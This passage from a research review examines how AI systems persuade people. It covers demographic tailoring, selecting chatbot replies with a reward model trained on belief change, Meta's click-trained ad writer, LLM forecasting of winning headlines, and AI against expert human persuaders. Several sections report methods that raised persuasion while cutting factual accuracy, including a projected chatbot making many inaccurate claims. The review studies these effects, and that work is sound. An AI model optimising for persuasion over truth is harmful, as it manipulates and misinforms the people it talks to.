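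*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) mistakenly cites the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data. The comparison was with humans, so the figure combines GPT-4's general skill at debating with whatever the personal data added. Carrella and colleagues report that GPT-4's advantage over humans dropped significantly without personal data but didn't disappear. The data therefore seem to have helped, but by less than 81%.

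### What the tailored messages had to beat

The table sets out what each experiment used as its baseline, what it measured and what tailoring gained.

| Experiment | Baseline | Outcome | Result of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues, one policy at a time | Best ad from a pretest | Policy support | About 70% more effect |
| Tappin and colleagues, several issues | Best ad from a pretest | Policy support | Slightly less effect |
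| Sorace and colleagues | One message built from the most popular parts | Support for net zero policies | Less effect overall |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | GPT-4 message without personal data | Policy support | 1.4 pp less, not significant |
| Argyle and colleagues | Generic GPT-4 message | Policy attitudes | No clear difference |
| Simchon and colleagues | Ads further from the reader's personality | Rated persuasiveness, 1–5 | 0.01 to 0.08 points per standard deviation |
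| Meguellati and colleagues | Same ad, people without the trait | Ratings and intentions, 1–5 | 0.43 to 0.60 points for GPT-3.5's openness ad, no gain for neuroticism |
| Salvi and colleagues | Human debater | Agreement after a debate | 81% higher odds |

Most experiments with disappointing results compared tailored messages with one good message sent to everyone. Many of those with positive results compared them with something a sensible persuader wouldn't send, such as an ad written for the opposite personality.

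The gap between a matched and a mismatched message is the matched message's gain over a generic one plus the mismatched message's loss against it. Only the gain is a benefit of personalisation, because anyone can avoid the loss by sending the generic message. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, correct tailoring beat false tailoring by 1.7 pp, or 55%, though the difference was not statistically significant. But both did worse than the generic message, false tailoring by 3.1 pp and correct tailoring by 1.4 pp.

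The messages about NATO are the starkest case. The generic message moved people by 8.37 pp, significantly more than either the correctly tailored messages (5.62 pp) or the falsely tailored ones (0.96 pp). The difference between the two tailored groups was also significant, and comparing only those two would have suggested that personal data make a message nearly six times as persuasive.

Ratings in Caffier and colleagues' charity experiments followed the same pattern. Their falsely personalised posts reversed the reader's profile, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post for young, non-religious, left-leaning women. In the second experiment, people rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts at 4.93 out of 7 when the tailoring was correct, 4.55 when it was false, and 4.94 when the posts were generic. The gap between correct and false tailoring therefore came from false tailoring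 lowering the ratings.

Simchon and colleagues did not test neutral ads, but their results allow a rough estimate of how one would have scored. If openness is normally distributed, people are on average about 0.8 standard deviations from the mean. On a five-point scale, a perfectly matched ad would then score only about 0.06 points higher than an ad aimed at someone of average openness, or about 0.02 with ChatGPT's coefficient.

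The choice of baseline doesn't explain all of the gains. Tappin and colleagues found a large gain over the best available ad, at least on immigration. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, personalised posts drew more of the bonus than generic ones, while the false posts drew almost the same share as the generic ones (11.0% against 11.1%). The gain was therefore real and not an avoided loss, at least when charities compete for a fixed ten-cent bonus.

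Some newer designs can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of the argument itself. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for systematic testing of personalisation, but in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, every persuasive text is personalised and the control group gets a neutral, untailored one. That design can compare one model with another, but any difference from the control group combines both effects.

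Alternatively, the researchers who found no effect may have used the wrong kind of information. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) studies replies meant to reduce online hostility and finds that context can make them more persuasive. A reply that addresses what somebody has just written may have an advantage over one tailored to their age and party.

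### Ratings, attitudes and the size of the gain

The positive results also rely more on people's ratings of how persuasive a message is, which are easier to shift than their attitudes. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, readers of correctly tailored messages were 4.3 pp more likely than readers of generic ones to say the text would convince someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. They had noticed the fit, at least slightly, but it didn't make the messages more convincing to them.

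Simchon and colleagues defend ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which self-reported persuasion correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. Carrella and colleagues acknowledge the usual objection that a correlation among individuals may not hold across messages. People who already agree with an ad may rate it as persuasive and also report favourable attitudes, even if the ad changed nothing. In response to this objection, Carrella and colleagues cite a long-running randomized study of anti-vaping ads, in which the ads that people found more persuasive at the start left them less susceptible to vaping much later. The earlier evidence on political and health messages was less encouraging, so a higher rating is weak evidence that a message will change more minds.

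Trust doesn't always change behaviour either. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments that varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality in conversations about giving to charity. The changes affected how much people trusted the chatbot and how empathetic they found it, but had no consistent effect on donations.

Small effects can sound large when they are applied to many people. Simchon and colleagues simulated 100,000 people, counting someone as persuaded if their rating of an ad rose above 3 out of 5. They estimated that removing a typical mismatch would persuade 2,490 more people, and that going from the worst possible match to the best would persuade 11,405 more. They point out that a fraction of a percentage point often decides an election, but a person can find an ad fairly persuasive without changing their vote. The baseline is again an ad that doesn't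 suit the reader.

The simulation also leaves out the option of putting the same effort into finding a better ad. Stafford plotted the data and found that the differences between ads were far larger than the effect of personalisation. Switching from a weak ad to a strong one would therefore have raised a campaign's ratings much more than matching its existing ads to people's openness.

Tailoring has a bigger effect in a wider review, a meta-analysis of 702 experimental tests cited by Simchon and colleagues. Matching a message to people's motivations had an average correlation of 0.17 with the outcome. If half the participants in a test got a matched message, that correlation corresponds to a gap of about 0.35 standard deviations, or 10 pp if answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. This is larger than the entire effect of GPT-4's untargeted messages in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment.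 Mismatched baselines and journals' preference for positive results may each explain part of the discrepancy. Some of these experiments also created the differences between people that the messages were matched to, whereas a campaign has to work with the frame of mind its audience is already in. In one experiment that Druckman describes, researchers first put Republicans into a particular frame of mind, such as wanting to be accurate, and then showed them a climate message that suited it.

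Giving a language model someone's demographics probably makes its message less than 1 pp more persuasive than its own generic message. The upper end of Hackenburg and Margetts' interval is 0.9 pp, Argyle and colleagues would have had trouble detecting an effect under 1.5 pp, and the estimated effect of personalisation in much larger chatbot trials was 0.43 pp. If a generic message moves people by about 6 pp, a gain of 0.43 pp is an improvement of 7%. Tappin and colleagues' immigration result remains the main reason to think the gain can sometimes be much larger, but they needed thousands of test subjects to learn which ad to show to whom.

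### When the tailoring goes wrong

The loss from mismatched messages matters to a persuader who has bad data or can't control who sees a message. Druckman describes research by Hersh and Schaffner in which appeals aimed at groups such as born-again Christians or Latinos did little to persuade members of those groups and put off people outside them. Flores and Coppock found that Spanish-language ads raised a candidate's support among bilingual voters but lowered it among people who spoke only English. The method used by Tappin and colleagues carries less of this risk because the ad that works best on a group doesn't have to mention that group.

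A small share of errors can cancel a small gain from tailoring. Suppose correct tailoring adds 0.43 pp to the effect of a generic message and false tailoring subtracts 3.1 pp, as it did in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment. The persuader would then need accurate data on about 88% of the audience to do as well as with the generic message. The true threshold is probably lower, because real databases are more likely to have one detail wrong about a person than every detail. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, false tailoring barely reduced donations, so accurate data on only about 4% of the audience would have been enough for a net gain.

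## Selection by a model trained on audience reactions

A reward model predicts how people will react to text that nobody has read yet, so it can be used to choose a chatbot's next reply. An A/B test can't, because the reply has to be ready in seconds and only one person will read it.

### From reactions to a reward model

The persuader collects reactions, such as clicks on ads or changes of opinion after a conversation, along with the text that prompted them. It then trains a model to predict the reaction from the text. The model can then score any number of new drafts using very little compute.

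The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n. A language model writes n drafts, the reward model scores them, and the persuader sends the one with the highest score. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which uses the scores as rewards to train the writing model to produce high-scoring drafts more often. Best-of-n requires n drafts for every message, but it works even with a company's closed model. Reinforcement learning takes more computation at the start, but afterwards a single draft per message is enough.

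The gain from best-of-n is still c(n)·r·τ, but r is now the correlation between the drafts' predicted and true effects. Extra drafts are a poor substitute for good predictions. If r is 0.3, choosing the best-scoring of 1,000 drafts gains 0.97τ on average, while choosing the best of only four drafts gains 1.03τ if their true effects are known. The winner's curse also applies, because the draft with the highest score is often one the reward model overrates.

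Selection by a reward model is blind in the sense that nobody has to state a theory of why a text works or have a profile of its reader, and the persuader may not know what the model rewards. Unlike an A/B test, however, the model predicts reactions from the words. In a conversation, it can also use what the listener has said so far. If someone mentions a mortgage, a reply about interest rates may score higher than it would with another listener. This counts as audience modelling under the earlier definition, even though the model learned it from data. A reward model that sees only the text of an ad is much closer to blind selection.

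### Choosing among twelve replies at every turn

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this method on political conversations in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). Across three experiments, they collected 76,977 responses from UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

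The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on another 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o, covering 707 issues, to predict from the dialogue so far how much a reply would change the listener's belief. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In an A/B test with 3,600 people per variant, as in the earlier example, the same number of conversations would be enough to compare only about 16 fixed messages.

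The researchers first used the reward model to choose replies from two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. This added 2.32 pp to a baseline effect of 7.3 pp, an increase of 32%. According to the 2025 preprint, the smaller model's effect rose from about 6 to 9 pp, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download a model of that size and run it on a good home computer, which widens the range of people who could use the method.

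If the gain built up evenly over seven turns, each choice among 12 replies added about 0.33 pp. An A/B test would need roughly 8,000 people to measure a single reply's effect with a standard error that small. The reward model can be much less accurate about any one reply, because small advantages add up over the conversation and over thousands of listeners.

Training the open models to imitate successful conversations worked much less well. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned them on 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment, which added only 0.26 pp, a statistically insignificant gain. One possible reason is that many of those dialogues succeeded because the listener was easy to persuade, in which case the models learned to copy whatever the chatbot happened to write to such people. The reward model was trained on failures as well as successes, so it had a better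 chance of learning which replies persuaded people.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* found the opposite pattern in an experiment with 835 Americans. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on persuasive arguments raised attitude change by 73%, compared with the same model trained only on conspiracy websites. The researchers then trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had persuaded people more than the other, but this added almost no further attitude change. This method, called preference optimisation, adjusts the writing model directly, without a separate reward model.

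The two results conflict less than they seem to. The preference pairs came from the same arguments that the model had already been trained to imitate, so training on them may have added little. The experiment was also small, with two groups of about 175 people. Its results are compatible with a gain from preference optimisation of up to about 33%, so it could have missed an improvement as large as the one from Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model.

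### Why the gain was smaller for the best models

Hackenburg and colleagues also used the reward model with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which their developers had already trained extensively as assistants. The average gain was only 0.63 pp, or 6% of the 9.8 pp baseline. There was no gain in the second experiment (−0.08 pp) and a gain of 0.80 pp in the third.

The researchers suggest that the developer-trained models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less variation to select from (a smaller τ in the formula). If the reward model's predictions were equally accurate for both kinds of model, the effects of the developer-trained models' replies would have to vary only about a quarter as much as those of the open models' replies. The developer-trained models may also have already been doing most of what the reward model scores highly. Selecting replies with the reward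 model added 1.15 checkable factual claims per conversation with the open models, but only 0.32 with the developer-trained models in the third experiment.

Hackenburg and colleagues think their method could have increased persuasion more. Each chatbot followed one of eight instructions, such as telling stories or citing evidence, and all 12 candidate replies followed the same one. Letting the reward model choose among replies written under different instructions would give it more varied options. This would probably help most with models whose replies are otherwise much alike.

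The table compares the reward model with other ways of making the chatbots more persuasive. The baselines differ, so the relative gains are only roughly comparable.

| Change | Gain (pp) | Effect without it (pp) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 | 32% |
| Reward model, developer-trained models | 0.63 | 9.8 | 6% |
| Personal data about the listener | 0.43 | 8.5 | 5% |
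| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 | 10.6 | 15% |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 | 27% |
| Conversation instead of a written message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 | 6.9 | 52% |

GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a written message, and about 36–42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversation, but their experiments were much smaller and used GPT-4.

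Personal data increased persuasion less than the reward model did with open models, but the two had similar effects with developer-trained models, given the uncertainty in both estimates. The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation: putting the listener's initial opinion and reasons in the chatbot's instructions, fine-tuning models on personal data, and giving the reward model the listener's opinion and reasons plus nine demographic and political details. None of these methods added more than 1 pp in any experiment. The chatbots without personal data could still respond to what people told them, so the 0.43 pp measures what a profile adds to a conversation.

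Instructing a model to use facts and evidence, rather than simply to be as persuasive as possible, increased persuasion about as much as the reward model did with open models, and it required no training data. Two strategies based on psychological theories did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal experiences. This is evidence against using those theories to make a chatbot more persuasive, though the models may have applied them badly.

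The 1.59 pp gain from scale is also uncertain for the best models. Among developer-trained models alone, the estimated gain from a tenfold increase was 0.32 pp, not reliably different from zero. Changes in how OpenAI trained GPT-4o after its initial training mattered more. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version was 3.50 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and Hackenburg and colleagues assume that the two were the same size. Developers have since released far stronger models than any in the study.

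### What more persuasion did to accuracy

The reward model's scores depended on belief change and did not penalize false claims. To see how this affected accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims counted as accurate.

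With the open models, the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Imitating successful dialogues raised accuracy by 4.89 points but barely affected persuasion. Other changes reduced accuracy much more than the reward model did. Instructing the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts and evidence cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%, and that version was 12.5 points less accurate than its predecessor.

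More persuasive chatbots generally made more factual claims. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 pp more persuasion. At that rate, the 1.15 extra claims from the reward model would explain only about 0.35 pp of its 2.32 pp gain. This calculation is rough because the rate comes from comparing instructions, but the reward model seems to have selected for something besides the number of claims.

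False claims may be a by-product of making so many factual claims, rather than the reason people change their minds. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make information up, it became no more persuasive. But this is a weak test, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In a second analysis, which controlled for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that inaccurate claims persuaded people more.

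The researchers also estimated how persuasive a chatbot would be if it combined the most effective model, instructions, training and personal data. Its average effect would be 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 across all the conditions they tested. Among people who initially disagreed, it would be 26.1 points. The chatbot would make 22.5 factual claims per conversation, about seven of them inaccurate (30%), compared with an average of 5.6 claims, about one of them inaccurate (16%).

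### Training a writer on advertising clicks

Meta has used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write ads that get more clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, AdLlama, and its first large trial. AdLlama is part of a tool that suggests other versions of an advertiser's text. The advertiser can edit or ignore the suggestions and run up to five versions of an ad.

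The training data came from advertisers who had tried several texts for one ad while keeping its image, title and target audience the same. The team paired these texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as better. Using pairs removes much of the influence of the product and the picture, which would otherwise make a dull text for a popular product look good. The reward model learned to score the better text in each pair higher. The team also tried a model that predicted click-through rates directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

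Even in these pairs, two texts with identical targeting may have reached different people because of the divergent delivery described earlier, so the reward model could have learned partly from who saw each text.

AdLlama started as a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained to imitate curated examples of ad writing. The team then used reinforcement learning to raise its scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. They also penalized length because its ads tended to be too long.

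The trial ran for ten weeks, from February to April 2024, and covered 34,849 American advertisers. Meta randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or the imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1% (p = 0.03). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

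The study compared AdLlama with another language model, so it doesn't show how much either model improved on human writing. Part of the gain may also have come from ordinary selection. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions without creating more ads, which gave Facebook's system more texts to choose from for each ad. The 6.7% gain is therefore the effect of the whole tool, including the advertisers' choices and Facebook's delivery.

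Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, acknowledge that advertisers ultimately want purchases, not clicks. They trained on clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. They used only one round of training on old data. In principle, Meta could keep retraining AdLlama on the results of its own ads, which would be the repeated selection described earlier. Their trial doesn't show how long the gains would continue.

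### A bandit and a language model in the same trial

*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared selection more directly with a language model's own judgement, in a four-week trial of messages encouraging physical activity. The 54 participants were mostly young adults at a university. Each day they answered questions about their mood and motivation and wrote a few words about their situation. They then received a message from one of five systems, chosen at random, and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5.

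Each message used one of four techniques. It encouraged the person to track their own activity, described the benefits of exercise, described the harms of inactivity, or compared the person with others. The table shows how each system chose a technique and wrote the message.

| Choice of technique | Writing | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Fixed template | 2.62 |
| Bandit | Fixed template | 2.76 |
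| Language model | Language model | 3.79 |
| Language model with past messages and ratings | Language model | 3.89 |
| Bandit | Language model | 3.79 |

Messages from the language model scored about one point higher than templates. The contextual bandit used people's answers about their motivation to decide what to send, but it made no significant difference with either kind of message.

The bandit had little chance of making a large difference. In Hofer and colleagues' adjusted results, the best technique, describing the benefits of exercise, scored only about 0.3 points above the average of the four, so always choosing it would have gained much less than the language model's writing did. The language model already chose this technique 60–70% of the time without learning from ratings, while the bandit kept trying the others. Each version of the bandit also had fewer than 200 ratings to learn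 from.

The trial shows that choosing among four techniques has little value when the alternative is a message that responds to what someone has just written. In interviews, participants complained about getting a generic reply after describing their situation in detail. A bandit with hundreds of varied messages and thousands of users might do better. The trial measured how helpful people found the messages, not whether they exercised more.

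### Forecasting winners without new feedback

A language model is trained on a lot of text about people, so it might be able to pick the most persuasive messages without any data on reactions to similar ones. If so, a persuader could select from thousands of drafts without an audience to test them on.

Headlines are the best-studied case. The older models that Ye and colleagues tested struggled to pick winning Upworthy headlines without training on past tests. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) tested newer models on 2,892 pairs of headlines. The headlines in each pair came from the same story and had significantly different click-through rates.

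Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 picked the winner 72.1% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, which Ye and colleagues' survey respondents did not clearly beat. A simple statistical model trained on earlier Upworthy tests did slightly better than Opus, at about 75%. A small open model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, scored only 53.7% when Jung and An asked it which headline it would click. After training on earlier clicks, it scored 86.5% or 87.4%, depending on the training method. A trained version with only 0.6 billion parameters scored 83.2%, still well above Opus.

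Giving the untrained models examples or personas didn't close the gap. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 reached 71.2% when shown ten similar pairs with their results. Combining eight invented personas gave 71.0% on a smaller set of 600 pairs, about the same as asking Opus once. Jung and An also cite a study in which a panel of ten personas ranked Upworthy headlines worse than one generic reader did. Simulating a varied audience doesn't seem to help much with this task.

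One reason for the gap is that the models misjudged what people click on. Headlines with question marks tended to lose, but the untrained Qwen model favoured them. Opus correctly counted question marks against a headline, but gave them less than half their real weight. Training on clicks corrected the error without anyone having to identify it.

These accuracy figures apply to clear winners, so the task was easier than an editor's. When the best trained model chose among all the headlines in a test, about four on average, it picked the one with the highest measured click-through rate only 47% of the time. That is no better than Ye and colleagues' trained models, though the two sets of tests differ. The Upworthy data are public, so Opus's training data may have included some of the winning headlines, in which case 72.1% would overstate its accuracy on new ones.

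Training on reactions also helped Qwen predict which short videos would get more likes. On 200 new videos, the trained Qwen model was right 78% of the time and Sonnet 58%. Neither model was good at predicting how long people would watch.

In news recommendation, by contrast, knowing the individual reader was much more useful than knowing what people click on in general. The task was to pick which of several articles a particular reader had clicked, and random guessing would be right 21.8% of the time. Training on clicks brought the Qwen model to 28.9%, and adding the reader's history raised that to 38.2%. In a separate sample, Sonnet did just as well with the history and no training on clicks. This is probably because the articles were about different subjects, and people's interests differ more than their reactions to two headlines for the same story. A persuader who can choose the topic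 may therefore gain more from audience modelling than one who can choose only the wording.

Forecasting changes of opinion is harder, but language models have done surprisingly well at it. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The differences between its average answers under different conditions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. The later published version covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training.

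GPT-4 may rank ten ads for the same candidate less accurately than its correlation of 0.85 across 70 experiments suggests. Those experiments covered many subjects, and it is easier to tell a strong intervention on one subject from a weak one on another than to separate similar messages. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* reports that the correlations were low for field experiments and for differences between demographic groups. GPT-4 was therefore better at predicting what works on average than at predicting who responds differently, which personalisation requires.

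Results from field experiments are mixed. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy across 276 experiments from the economics literature. The predictions were less accurate for experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are common subjects of political persuasion. Because the experiments were already in the literature, the models' training data may have included some of the results.

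Models also tend to exaggerate effects. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), simulated people took part in the same five experiments as real ones. The simulated effects had correlations above 0.9 with the real ones but were typically five to eight times too large. Five experiments are too few to establish the correlation firmly. As with human forecasters, exaggeration matters more for setting a budget than for choosing a message.

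As with headlines, training on real responses improves these forecasts. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues used 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Fine-tuning made the model's predictions align 36% better with people's actual answers in studies it had never seen.

Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, warns that a system that predicts people's responses doesn't necessarily understand them, but this may not matter to a persuader who only wants to pick the most persuasive message. In the running example, with τ at 0.5 pp, testing ten variants on 36,000 people gains 0.54 pp. Using a forecaster to choose among 100 drafts would gain as much with no test subjects if its predictions correlated at 0.43 with the true effects. No study here measures that correlation for persuasive messages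 on a single issue. If it were 0.43, using the forecasts to pick ten of the 100 drafts and then testing those ten on the same 36,000 people would gain about 0.85 pp.

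## Whether a persuader in conversation needs to understand the listener

A forecaster can pick good messages without understanding anyone, but conversation seems to require more. A persuader who can ask questions and hear objections should do better by working out what the other person believes and wants, and acting on it. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persuader can succeed without using it to plan in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*.

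### A game that rewards asking first

In their game, a persuader tries to win a target over to one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, and the target starts with five. The target's own likes and dislikes vary from game to game.

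Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. The target prefers C given the five facts it has, and would prefer B if it learned everything. It will choose A if it learns two particular facts without learning two others that favour B. The persuader therefore fails if it reveals nothing or everything. No standard pitch works for long either, because the target's preferences keep changing.

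The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the revealed version of the game, but has to find out in the hidden version. The first target was a bot that answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything. It accepted every fact it heard, was unaffected by rhetoric, and always picked the proposal that best fitted its assigned values.

Guessing rarely works against this bot. If a persuader reveals n facts at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

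(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then including both helpful ones. The product peaks at 7.5% when n is six. To do much better, the persuader has to ask what the target knows and likes and work out how each fact would change its choice before revealing any.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 won 6% of the hidden games, no better than chance, while human persuaders won 29%. In the revealed games, o3 won 65% and humans won 22%. So o3 was far better than people at working out which facts to disclose, but only when it already had the information it needed about the target. In the hidden games it asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 against 6.1) and disclosed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5). In one game it opened by praising a proposal because it would speed up development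 and raise public trust, and only later learned that the target bot disliked both.

An earlier round of the research suggests that models failed partly because they weren't in the habit of asking questions. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested o1-preview, an older OpenAI model, on the hidden game. A hint that it could ask questions didn't help. Showing it one well-played game raised its success rate from 20% to 60%, and making it choose explicitly between asking and telling at every turn raised the rate to 80%. Each variation had only 20 games, so these figures are imprecise, but the improvements are too large to be luck. Weaker models also asked more questions under these conditions but didn't win more often, so asking is not enough on its own.

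### When the target is a person

Moore and colleagues then replaced the bot with human targets. In the second experiment, the targets played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fitted those values. In the third, they acted on their own views. The table shows how often each kind of persuader won.

| Target | What the target knows and values | o3 | Human persuaders |
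|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person playing a role | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own views | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with their own views | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

Across the hidden and revealed games combined, o3 won more often than human persuaders, by 58% to 35% with role-players and by 66% to 45% with people acting on their own views. But its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed games. Across both experiments, o3 won 32 of the 66 hidden games and humans won 36 of 101, a gap of about 13 percentage points that could be due to chance. The hidden games therefore show that o3 did about as well as human persuaders, or better, although it had done much worse than they did at persuading the bot.

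The samples were small, and the 94% comes from 18 games. The researchers excluded about three-quarters of o3's games in the third experiment because the target's first choice didn't fit the values they had inferred from a survey. With looser exclusions, o3 still did significantly better than humans in the revealed games, but being shown the target's values no longer improved its own results significantly.

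o3 did not win by planning better. In the hidden games with role-players, it asked only 0.4 questions per game. Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts, and o3 would have won only 2% of the time.

One reason for the difference is that the bot kept its first choice when two proposals looked equally good, while a person could give the persuader the benefit of the doubt. People also reveal what they care about, for example by asking which option is best for the environment. But if o3 had used such remarks to choose better facts, those facts should have persuaded the bot too, so o3 must also have used arguments that work only on people. In one transcript, it seemed to try to change the target's values by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

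The role-players' final choices were never worse for them than the bot's would have been, and in 19% of games they were better, so none of this means that o3 was tricking them into bad choices.

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade without planning around the other person's mind. The evidence supports that, but it doesn't show that o3 had no understanding of its listeners. Talking about the environment to someone who has just asked about it takes some understanding, though no planning. The researchers also acknowledge that o3 may have failed against the bot because it is generally weak at multi-step planning, or because it was not used to such an uncooperative partner.

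### Newer models and better theory of mind

These results come from one model from early 2025. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on a related task. Each model had to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. For example, to make someone wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, it could let them see the clock there, send them out and then move it. On tasks involving a false belief, GPT-5 succeeded 80% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48%, Claude Opus 4.1 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34%. GPT-5 was the only model to beat the human participants.

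GPT-5 could therefore plan several steps ahead to change what others believed. However, it knew everything the characters had seen, and they always went where it sent them. The task is therefore more like Moore and colleagues' revealed games, in which o3 was already strong, and it doesn't test whether a model will ask questions before arguing. Far stronger models have appeared since, so o3's 6% is a poor guide to what current models would do in the hidden game.

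A model with better theory of mind may not be much better in conversation. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) used training and prompts to raise the scores of GPT-4o and a small Llama model on written theory-of-mind tests. The changes did not significantly help either model work with users on maths, coding or editing. In counselling conversations, they raised overall ratings, which were already around 7.5, by at most 0.21 points. The researchers did not test persuasion, and both models are old. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) argues instead that most persuasive systems work less well over the long term because they do not explicitly model mental states. It proposes a system that infers the listener's mental states step by step before choosing a strategy.

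### AI against expert persuaders

If reading a listener matters a great deal, people who persuade for a living should have an advantage over a language model, because they should be good at it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* covers seven comparisons of language models with human persuaders, found in a search up to May 2025, and reports no overall difference (0.02 standard deviations). Most of those studies used models no newer than GPT-4, and many tested a single written message.

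Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran a much harder test, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three of their four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, texted with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders included several versions of Claude and GPT, as well as Grok and Gemini. All were instructed to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had done best in earlier tests, so the AI side already benefited from some selection by results.

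The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the policies that everyone argued about. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay before bonuses | Preparation | Effect on opinion (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
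|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | £24 | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | £30 | 16 hours of research, 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems were nearly three times as persuasive as random laypeople and about 55% more persuasive than the elite debaters were before coaching. Among listeners who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 percentage points, 4 points below the AI average.

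In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinion had faded when the researchers contacted listeners again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a second donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

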